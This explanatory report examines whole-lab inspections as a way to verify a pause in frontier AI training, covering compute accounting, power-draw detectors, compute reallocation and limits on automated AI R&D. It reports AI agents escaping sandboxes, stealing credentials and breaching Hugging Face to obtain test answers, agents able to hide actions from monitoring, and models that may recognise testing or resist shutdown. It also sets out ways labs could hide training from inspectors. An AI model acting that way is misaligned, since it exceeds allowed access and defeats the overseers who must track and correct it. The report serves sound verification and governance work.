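# Whole-lab inspections as a temporary way to verify a pause in frontier AI development

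## What a pause would stop, and why someone would have to check

A pause in frontier AI development is an agreed or imposed halt to making the most capable AI models more capable, while existing models may stay in use. It would bind the frontier labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plus any state project working at the same level. No international agreement of this kind exists as of December 2026. Much of the argument over whether one could exist is about verification, or how each party would learn that the others had stopped. Whole-lab inspection is one way to verify a pause, by placing people inside the labs to check.

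### Training, inference and compute

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next fragment of each passage in an enormous body of text, code and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved those predictions. A frontier lab does this on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

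Post-training is further training that adds skills or shapes behavior. Some of it uses worked examples, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as ChatGPT's answer to a question, without changing its weights.

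All of these activities consume compute, which here means specialized AI chips and the time they run. The usual unit is the accelerator-hour, one AI chip available for one hour. A cluster of 10,000 chips offers 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month (10,000 × 24 × 30). That total limits what a lab could have done with the cluster that month, but it isn't enough to determine what the lab did, since many of the same chips can be used to train a model one day and serve customers the next. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to tell apart, because much of the work in such a training run is inference, with the model generating attempts at a task.

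A pause would certainly stop the pre-training of new frontier models. It would also have to stop post-training that makes a model more capable, because a lab barred from pre-training can still improve its existing models considerably this way. Inference for customers could continue.

Inference inside the lab is a difficult case for a pause because labs now use their own models as programmers and research assistants. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code that went into its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems is called automated AI R&D. It runs on chips like any other inference, but it helps produce the next model. If a pause allowed it, every lab could stockpile better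 training methods to use once the pause ended.

### How the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. The models then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were being given. On July 28, while the industry was still shaken by the incident, employees of the leading labs published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that more than 1,200 people initially signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week later, *STATEMENT* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, put the number above 1,300.

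The signatories began with the leading companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the letter's text, which thezvi reproduced the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to back it up, rather than to pause now.

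Companies would want somebody else to check on them because they face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking ranks whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither did. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, and even if the labs all promise to slow down together, each has to worry that the others are still training. Verification doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, but it can shorten the time during which a cheat profits before the others find out and respond.

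On August 5, eight days after the statement, AI Frontiers published *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. They proposed that governments could check compliance by sending people instead of relying on new monitoring technology. They were answering a common objection that a slowdown deal with China must wait for years of research into technology that protects each side's secrets and withstands a determined state's attempts to defeat it.

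They called the approach whole-lab inspection and credited its premise to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Inspectors from the United States and China would get broad physical access to frontier labs and read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and telemetry (automatic records of what the machines are doing). The inspectors could look at everything and question the staff, but they could not operate anything.

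Labs already log their experiments and computing jobs for their own purposes, and Choussat and Khoja wrote that many also record employees' screens and keystrokes. An inspector would need a login and a desk, but no new technology. As a precedent, they cited nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads by hand for more than two decades.

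That precedent shows that bitter rivals will sometimes let each other's inspectors in, but it is a weaker guide to how inspections of AI labs should work. A warhead is still a warhead between visits, whereas a training run is temporary and uses general-purpose chips that can also serve customers. An inspector who comes twice a year and finds the chips serving customers learns only what they were doing on those two days. The proposal therefore relies heavily on logs and on people stationed at the lab.

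### Checking one's own companies, and checking a rival's

Choussat and Khoja separated two settings that debates about a pause often treat as one. In a domestic pause, a government checks its own companies. It can demand records, take testimony under oath and prosecute people who lie. A firm that cheats has to hide its training from the state whose laws, courts and power grid it depends on. Choussat and Khoja expected that a government could set up domestic inspections quickly if a political shock created the will to do so.

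In an international pause, rival states check each other. Inspectors work on foreign soil, and the host government may want its labs to cheat. It could help them by lending a secret data center or making sure that employees keep quiet, and it has technical means that few firms could match. The skeptics whom Choussat and Khoja set out to answer worry that China could fake the workloads on its chips, physically extract the cryptographic keys that monitoring hardware depends on, or flip individual bits with a laser. Inspectors on the premises avoid some of these problems because they don't have to rely on a tamper-proof device to learn what a lab is doing. But they can't inspect a data center that the host has kept secret. To find those, Choussat and Khoja rely on tracking chip production and sales, so their argument depends on how accurate that tracking is.

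The domestic version would be much easier, but people disagree about whether it would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favors slowing down, with government limits on the pace and some coordination with China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

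*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Whether a government can pause only its own labs and keep that lead depends on how much time safety needs. Those labs could still be ahead after a pause of a few months, but a pause of years would outlast the lead and let labs it doesn't bind overtake them.

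The politics of late 2026 favor neither version. In September, President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press).

### Two halts in 2026, seen from outside

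Labs have, however, stopped some of their own training voluntarily, and those episodes show how little an announcement lets an outsider confirm.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task in a supposedly sealed environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its latest models, and also inference in which they used tools. ChatGPT and the interface other companies use to access OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

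It is unclear when the pause began. OpenAI announced the halt on September 25, and Condon placed the decision on that day, hours after the company had disclosed a different set of incidents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Both can be true if the machines stopped on the 20th and OpenAI only announced it on the 25th. The public record doesn't show whether that happened, and the five days in question are almost half of an eleven-day pause.

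The end of the pause was even less clear. OpenAI said on October 23 that training had resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, outsiders could confirm for themselves that ChatGPT still worked, but anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have thought training was still paused.

Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review concerned security and not the pause, but the same limitation applies to verifying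 a pause, because access at one time is poor evidence about what a company did later.

Anthropic's case is harder to check, even though the company explained its reasons more openly. On November 30 Amodei announced that it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). In the passage StanislavKrym quoted, he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. A halted run leaves a break in the records, with chips busy one day and idle or reassigned the next, but a run that hasn't begun looks the same as one nobody planned. To confirm the delay, an outsider would need Anthropic's internal schedule, to see that the company had meant to start in November, and its chip records, to see that it didn't.

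Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, might be able to examine both. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. They are the closest thing to lab inspectors that exists. But he wants them to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described, which falls short of accounting for every large computing job. Anthropic's arrangement is also voluntary, so the Chinese government would have no particular reason to rely on it when deciding whether to stop its own labs.

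Confirming the six-week delay would also not show how much it slowed progress toward dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's other research and development continued, and Lifland reported that his group's model put the resulting setback at a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Such forecasts depend on many assumptions, but the gap between six weeks and three days is large enough to show that even a perfectly verified halt to one activity may slow a lab very little if the others continue.

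"Pause" had already meant different things that summer. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In both cases the public heard about the stop after most or all of it was over.

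None of this suggests that either company lied, but a dishonest lab could have issued the same statements as an honest one. A rival deciding whether to halt its own training needs some way to tell them apart.

### Three questions to ask of any claim

Any claim about a pause can be tested by asking what evidence would show a violation, how large a violation could go unseen, and for how long.

If OpenAI claimed that it trained no frontier model between September 20 and October 1, any evidence against the claim would be in job logs, chip and power records, and the memories of staff. Someone who had only the company's press releases could miss a violation that used OpenAI's entire research fleet, and might not learn of it until an employee talked. An inspector who read the job logs would be able to detect much smaller violations, and detect them much sooner, but only on the machines those logs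 cover.

The second and third questions are best considered together, because what a cheat gains depends roughly on the number of hidden chips multiplied by how long they run. A thousand hidden chips running for ten months yield the same 7.2 million accelerator-hours as ten thousand running for one month. A method that misses small clusters may therefore be good enough for a pause of a few weeks but inadequate for one that lasts years.

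## Turning the pause into claims that inspectors can check

During a pause, a frontier lab still serves customers and fixes bugs, so inspectors will find chips running and staff at their desks whether or not development has stopped. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "pacing", the looser idea of choosing how fast AI development goes, is similarly vague: "no one knows what that means". Before anyone can inspect a pause, its negotiators have to break it into narrower claims, each with a rule and with evidence that would reveal a violation.

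Six claims cover most of what pause proposals require. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to verify. It assumes that the inspectors already know about every machine involved, because they could not verify any of the six claims if a site were hidden.

| Claim | Rule in checkable form | Evidence in the lab | Access needed | Judgment left to the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training run is under way | No training run exceeds 10²⁴ operations | Job logs, power draw, network traffic, staff messages | Read-only logs and entry to data centers | Little |
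| A data center only runs finished models | Fast links connect chips only within small groups | Cabling, switches, chip counts, camera footage | Repeated or constant physical access | Little, once both sides agree on the design |
| Shutdown controls work | Every job on the listed clusters stops within an agreed time of a halt order | Unannounced drills, power and job records | Presence at drills, with company staff operating the controls | Little about the drill, more about what it proves |
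| A stated share of compute serves outside customers | At least 70% of accelerator-hours each month go to outside customers | Computing records, bills, contracts | All computing records and some customer data | Moderate: who counts as outside, and what flows back |
| Post-training stays within limits | Labs train only on approved kinds of data, and test scores rise by no more than a set margin | Datasets, graders, training code, test results | Code, data and the models themselves | A great deal |
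| AI systems do no automated AI R&D | No model less than nine months old helps with AI research | Agents' transcripts and permissions, code history, interviews | Nearly everything that staff can see | Most of the decision |

### Large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

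Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, a plausible figure for training, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours, or about a month on 1,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the limit in about three days.

Frontier training runs are easy to detect because they are large. Each one uses thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange weight updates over the network. The software saves copies of the half-trained model so that the run can resume after a crash. Engineers take turns on call to restart it, and researchers discuss its progress on the company's chat channels. To hide the run, a lab would have to falsify all of these records consistently and keep many people from talking. Choussat and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, compared hiding a run to getting a plane off a runway without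 an air-traffic controller noticing.

That comparison works best for a single run in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so that no single site stands out. They also thought that a state could tolerate 20% slower training if that made it look like inference to an outside sensor. An inspector who can read the job logs from every site has a good chance of catching a run split across sites. Comparing the logs with physical measurements helps to detect training disguised as inference.

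Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such measurement by recording 23.4 hours of the electric current that a GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) drew while it idled, trained and ran inference. A detector fitted only to data from idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

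It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a detector each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But a frontier run would set off thousands of detectors together, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms. A bigger weakness is that the detector depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

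An inspector on the premises can help prevent this. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code while recording a chip's power draw during approved work, then compare later power draw with that baseline.

The remaining judgment is mostly about what counts as one run, since a lab could split a large run into stages and call the later ones something else. The rule could close that loophole by counting every operation that has gone into a model's weights since the pause began.

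### Converted data centers and shutdown controls

Some proposals would convert whole data centers to run finished models but not usefully train new ones. In the version Scher and Thiergart favored, the operator divides the chips into groups of, say, 128. Links within a group are fast, while links to the outside can carry text answers but are too slow for the weight updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the layout by counting chips, tracing cables and watching camera footage, without reading any code.

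Operators can still do some training in a converted building. At the rate used above, 128 H100s running for a month perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That is well below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban but within the range that would need approval, and it is enough for a lot of post-training. Conversion is therefore good evidence that nobody is doing frontier pre-training in the building, but weak evidence that nobody is running smaller jobs.

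Choussat and Khoja also listed kill switches among the things inspectors could verify, but did not describe how. The obvious method is a drill in which someone gives a halt order without warning and the inspectors time how long every job on the listed clusters takes to stop and how long the power draw takes to fall. Since the inspectors may only watch, the company's own staff would have to operate the controls.

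A successful drill doesn't prove that a company can shut down every copy of a model. Companies will resist cutting off paying customers, so most drills would probably cover one cluster at a time and wouldn't test whether the whole fleet can stop at once. A copy of the model in an unlisted data center would keep running. A drill with a model that isn't trying to avoid shutdown is also poor evidence that the company could stop a model that is trying to avoid it.

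### Compute reserved for customers

A government can also restrict development by requiring labs to use their compute for other things. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposed several domestic rules that do this. The simplest would require labs to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Any internal job would break this rule, whatever its purpose, so an auditor would check that none are running.

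The group regards the 100% rule as a stopgap. Staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company could generate training data early and save it for later. A lab could also get around the rule by arranging for an outside firm to buy access to its model, have the model attempt thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and send back the graded attempts. The computing records would show this as customer use. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything kept from customers' use. The auditor would then have to trace data and contracts as well as chips.

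The group's next option lowers the minimum for outside customers to 70% and reserves another 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for making the models more capable. Auditors could no longer treat every internal job as a violation, so they would need a full account of what the chips did.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how to produce one. The company logs each workload with its accelerator-hours and details such as the user, model and data. It then classifies the work as capabilities research or something else, and an independent auditor verifies the result. In the paper's illustrative example, a lab that isn't slowing down spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. A 70% minimum would be a drastic change for such a lab.

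Small errors matter when the allowance for capabilities is only 5%. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argued that their basic method is not robust enough for a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, a lab could use about 11% of its compute for capabilities research, more than double its allowance, without the auditor being able to prove it.

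Developers can also abuse the choice of unit. SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but point out that a company could choose the method and assign its chips to make its research share look as small as possible.

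### Publishing safety research instead of judging it

The 25% minimum for safety research raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide what counts. The company knows far more about its experiments than the auditor does, and many experiments advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it more useful.

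The AI Futures Project proposed to avoid most of these decisions by making labs publish all results and code from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A lab could still use this compute for capabilities research, but it would have much less reason to, because it would pay for all of the research and its competitors would share the benefits. The auditor would then mainly check that the lab has published every job in that part of the log, which takes much less judgment than deciding what each job was for.

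The exceptions still require some judgment. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, case by case, and the auditors would have to make sure that any capabilities progress was still published. Strict publication can also hold back safety work, since a lab that must reveal its code may avoid testing safety methods on its best models. The group suggested starting at about 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and moving toward 25% only if the system seemed to work.

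Publishing capabilities research removes a lab's private advantage from it, but doesn't prevent the research or stop others from using it. Under a pause that covers only American companies, Chinese labs could read the results too. The AI Futures Project recognized this problem and limited its domestic proposal to publishing safety research, while recommending much wider openness under an international agreement.

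### One coding dataset, two inspectors

Choussat and Khoja made a stronger claim about post-training, writing in AI Frontiers that inspectors could see which abilities a training dataset targets and measure how much the model improves afterward. They said these checks would provide "clear criteria" for what to disallow. A slowdown agreement could then permit safety training and some narrow scientific work while blocking improvements in general abilities such as coding.

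Suppose a lab under such an agreement submits 200,000 programming tasks as safety training. Each task gives the model a program with a security flaw, and a grader rewards the model for fixing the flaw without breaking the program. The lab argues that a model trained this way will write fewer bugs that criminals can exploit.

One inspector approves the dataset because every task is about security and the lab sensibly measures success by how often the model writes vulnerable code. Choussat and Khoja's examples of permitted training include formally verified code, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A second inspector rejects the dataset because repairing the flaws requires the model to read unfamiliar code, find the cause of a problem, change the program and test the result. An AI system that helps build the next model needs the same skills.

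Both inspectors have read the same files and understand them correctly. They disagree about whether to judge the dataset by its purpose or its side effects, and more access won't settle that.

The second criterion, measured improvement, helps only partly. Suppose that after training, the share of vulnerable code falls from 20% to 8%, while the model's score on a general programming test rises from 60% to 63%. Choussat and Khoja would allow safety training that doesn't produce a "large increase in capabilities". One inspector may call three points a side effect, while another may find that the whole gain came from the hardest tasks, the ones that matter for AI research. The agreement could set a limit of two points in advance, but a lab could then run five rounds of training that each add 1.5 points. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare every new version with the model as it stood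 when the pause began.

The test scores may mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that current evaluations aren't robust to models that recognize when they are being tested, and concludes that an unexpected gain can only show a need for further investigation. Testing also detects a forbidden improvement only after the improved model exists and the lab knows that the method works. Inspectors can then keep the model from customers, but the researchers will still know how they trained it.

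Negotiators could settle such disputes in advance by deciding which kind of mistake they prefer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argued that it is much better to count harmless work as capabilities research than to miss real capabilities research. They wanted a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way, and suggested dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proved too hard to judge. Under that approach, the second inspector's view would prevail, and the lab couldn't use the dataset even if it would have made the model safer.

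Choussat and Khoja are therefore right that inspectors could enforce a list of approved datasets and a numerical limit on test scores. But those rules are cruder than the fine-grained control Choussat and Khoja describe, and they leave most of the judgment to whoever approves the datasets.

### Research that needs only a few chips

Research is even harder to verify, because a useful experiment can be very small. Scher cited a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. That total is a thousandth of the draft treaty's limit for a training run. On the earlier assumptions, it is about 700 accelerator-hours, or 0.01% of what a 10,000-chip cluster offers in a month.

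Choussat and Khoja suggested that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. That makes sense for large experiments, but it would put a 700-hour job near the end of the list.

Scher gave several reasons why a ban on research might still be partly verifiable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ideas are worth keeping. Few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the frontier, so it is feasible to interview and monitor them. Most people and companies also obey the law. Scher guessed that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but called the figure speculative.

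Automation weakens the second and third of these reasons. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but it no longer needs many rare experts who might talk to an inspector or fear prison. Automation also helps verification in one way, because constant surveillance raises fewer legal and moral objections when the target is an AI system rather than a person.

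How easily inspectors can check a ban also depends on its wording. A ban on all new training is relatively easy to check because physical measurements can help distinguish training from inference. Banning research that "advances capabilities" would be harder to check, since it depends on why someone ran an experiment, which inspectors can't determine from these measurements.

Scher listed 28 ways to verify or support research restrictions. Only three clearly require people on the premises: full-time auditors, secure workplaces that keep out personal devices, and searches and inspections under an international warrant. Another nine need access to a lab's records, models or machines, but inspectors could do much of that work remotely. These nine include automated code review, monitoring of employees' computers, and checks on the content of inference. The other 16, such as whistleblower programs,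 intelligence gathering and oversight of chip factories, don't require anyone to be in the lab.

Scher expected automated methods to work best for monitoring known labs, with humans stepping in only when something looks suspicious. Choussat and Khoja had a different emphasis, but neither approach is enough on its own. Automated code review can only examine the code it receives, and Scher acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to confirm that every required review takes place. People inside the lab can look for machines and projects that the automated system doesn't cover.

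### When the models do the research

A complete ban on automated AI R&D would disrupt almost everything a lab does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's R&D work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Inspectors would find AI being used in R&D all day and would have to decide which uses count as automated R&D.

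The AI Futures Project suggested an age limit instead, under which labs could do AI R&D only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei has proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a related idea, called a freeze, that would bar models above a fixed capability level from AI R&D. An age limit is easier to check than a freeze, because inspectors can find a model's age in training records but would need uncertain tests to measure its capability.

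But a model's age is a poor proxy for its capability if the rule exempts small models. SB 27's waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues warned that training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold could probably outperform larger models that had completed a wait of several months.

Under an age limit, the auditor would also have to decide whether a newer model is doing AI R&D. The AI Futures Project thought this was doable "with some iteration". An agent that designs a new training algorithm is clearly doing AI R&D, and one that repairs the billing page clearly isn't. An agent that speeds up the lab's inference software is harder to classify, because its work lowers the cost of both serving customers and future reinforcement learning.

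The auditor also needs to know about every chip that could be running the newer model. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that even rules that don't mention compute depend on verified compute records, since a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed several kinds of evidence that could help. A shift of compute toward internal inference may mean that models are doing more of the research, though labs would still have to develop systems that sort their computing by purpose. Time-tracking software could show how human researchers spend their days, and surveys could show how far AI influences major decisions. The paper also proposed lists of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. An inspector could compare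 such a list with the agents' activity logs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much R&D its AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its compute goes, with outside evaluators monitoring the figures.

Inspectors could more easily enforce narrower rules. Choussat and Khoja suggested limiting how long agents may work on their own and preventing them from starting training runs. Inspectors would find most violations in the logs, but a lab could obey both rules and still automate most of its research by having agents design the runs and a person approve each one. Bodkin and colleagues quoted a researcher who said in a survey that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it was meant to address.

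Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to make human approval more meaningful. The people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to an independent auditor without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The audits would test whether people understand the research, but they may understand it well even if an AI did nearly all of it.

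Interviews also become less useful as staff know less about the details of the work. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Someone in that position could answer an inspector honestly and still know little about what the agents had done. The inspector would have to rely on the agents' records, which are far too long for people to read in full. Choussat and Khoja proposed searching them with either the company's agents or trusted outside AI systems. If inspectors suspected the company of cheating, they would need the outside systems, because the company could have instructed its own agents to overlook the evidence.

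## What inspectors would see and do inside a lab

Under whole-lab inspection, an inspector could see nearly everything a senior employee can, but change none of it. Choussat and Khoja likened this to having "the visibility of a CISO" (the chief information security officer, responsible for a company's computer security) without the power to operate the company's systems.

Inspectors could work beside the staff in offices and data centers and examine the machines by hand. They could also trace a single job through the lab's telemetry, work logs, code repositories and communications. For example, telemetry might show that 4,000 chips have been busy since Tuesday. Inspectors could then check the work log to see who started the job, read its code in the repository, and read what engineers wrote about it in the chat channels. Someone could falsify any one of these records, but it would be much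 harder to keep them all consistent for months while working alongside inspectors.

The read-only rule protects inspectors, whom the lab could blame for failed runs if they were able to start or stop jobs, and it protects the lab from sabotage by an inspector working for a rival state. But it also prevents inspectors from rerunning a suspicious job to check whether it matches its label. They depend on logs that the lab's own software writes. An administrator might edit those logs before anyone opens them, so without a safeguard, inspectors have to trust the people who run the servers. Choussat and Khoja did not discuss this problem. One remedy is to copy each record, as soon as it appears, to storage where the lab can add records but not alter existing ones.

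### Counting chips and hours

Choussat and Khoja described the inspectors' access but not their daily work. A sensible routine would begin with an inventory, in which inspectors would record the serial number, location and owner of every chip and compare the list with the lab's purchase and delivery records. They would also note which jobs are running and save the test scores of every current model, because they can't judge later improvements without earlier scores to compare against.

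Checking every server would be tedious but manageable. Many AI servers hold eight chips, so a lab with 100,000 chips would have about 12,500 servers. At two minutes per server, ten inspectors could check them all in about a week. Chips that the lab rents in other companies' buildings would take longer to check, and chips it hasn't declared won't be on the inspectors' list.

If the inspectors plan to measure electric current, as Kimpson did, they should also record the chips doing permitted work during this first stage. They should pick the jobs themselves and stay in the room, so that the lab can't slip training into the recording. Leaving permitted work out of the recording is less of a worry because the omission is easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idling, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip idled.

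From then on, the inspectors compare the accelerator-hours available each day with the hours that the lab's records account for. For example, a hypothetical lab with 100,000 accelerators has 72 million accelerator-hours in 30 days (100,000 × 24 × 30). Even if its records account for 97% of them, including customer traffic, research, repairs and idle time, 2.16 million hours remain unexplained. That is equivalent to 3,000 accelerators running continuously for the 30 days.

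At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilization, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so the unexplained hours are enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

Whether that is alarming depends on what the inspectors are trying to verify. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would exceed 10²⁶ training operations by 2026. The forecast is old, and the largest runs may now be well above that level. But even a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 69 million accelerator-hours, or 96% of the example lab's monthly total. Using only the unexplained hours, the lab would need 32 months to finish it. Records this good would therefore be strong evidence that the lab isn't training a new frontier model from scratch on these machines, at least during a pause of a year or two.

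They would be much weaker evidence about anything smaller. The unexplained hours could be enough for three training runs at the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, or about 3,100 research experiments of 700 hours each. The lab's records would have to account for more than 99% of the month's hours to rule out even one run at the treaty's limit. A lab with a million chips would need to account for more than 99.9%, because the limit stays the same while the total number of hours grows.

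Many gaps will have ordinary causes, such as a crashed job that the software failed to record or a server sent for repair without the right form. A clever cheat would probably log the hidden training as idle time, which would leave no gap. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of a lab's compute is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't entered use. For the lab with 100,000 chips, that would be more than five million chip-hours in which nobody expects to see any work. But chips draw far more power when training than when idle, so inspectors could cheaply check the reported idle time with power meters.

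The inspectors and the lab also have to agree on how to count chip-hours. A newer chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an older one, so a mixed fleet needs conversion rates. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in such accounting could create loopholes in rules based on compute. A lab that can choose its conversion rates after the pause begins could make some missing hours appear accounted for without hiding any chips.

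### Choosing which jobs to read

After inspectors have accounted for the hours, they still need to find out whether the recorded jobs are what they appear to be. They can't read every job closely, and a random sample is less helpful than one might expect.

Suppose a fraction p of jobs break the rules and inspectors draw n jobs at random from a very long log. Each job drawn has a probability of 1 − p of following the rules, so the chance that the sample includes at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of jobs are violations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. If only one job in 10,000 is a violation, that chance falls to 3%, and the inspectors would need to read about 30,000 jobs to bring it back to 95%.

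A forbidden training run could easily be one job among tens of thousands, so inspectors should start with the largest jobs. This is practical because the lab's accelerator-hours limit how many large jobs it can run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 accelerator-hours at the rate used above, so at most 103 would fit into the lab's month, and inspectors could read every one. At 10²³ operations the maximum is about 1,000 jobs, which a good-sized team could still read. But more than 100,000 experiments of 700 accelerator-hours would fit, so inspectors would have to go back to sampling for jobs that small.

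Inspectors could choose randomly among the remaining jobs, weighting each job by the compute it used. Larsen and Dean suggested something similar for public reports: a company would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. With 30 draws weighted by compute, a project that used 10% of the group's compute would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and a project that used 1% would have a 26% chance.

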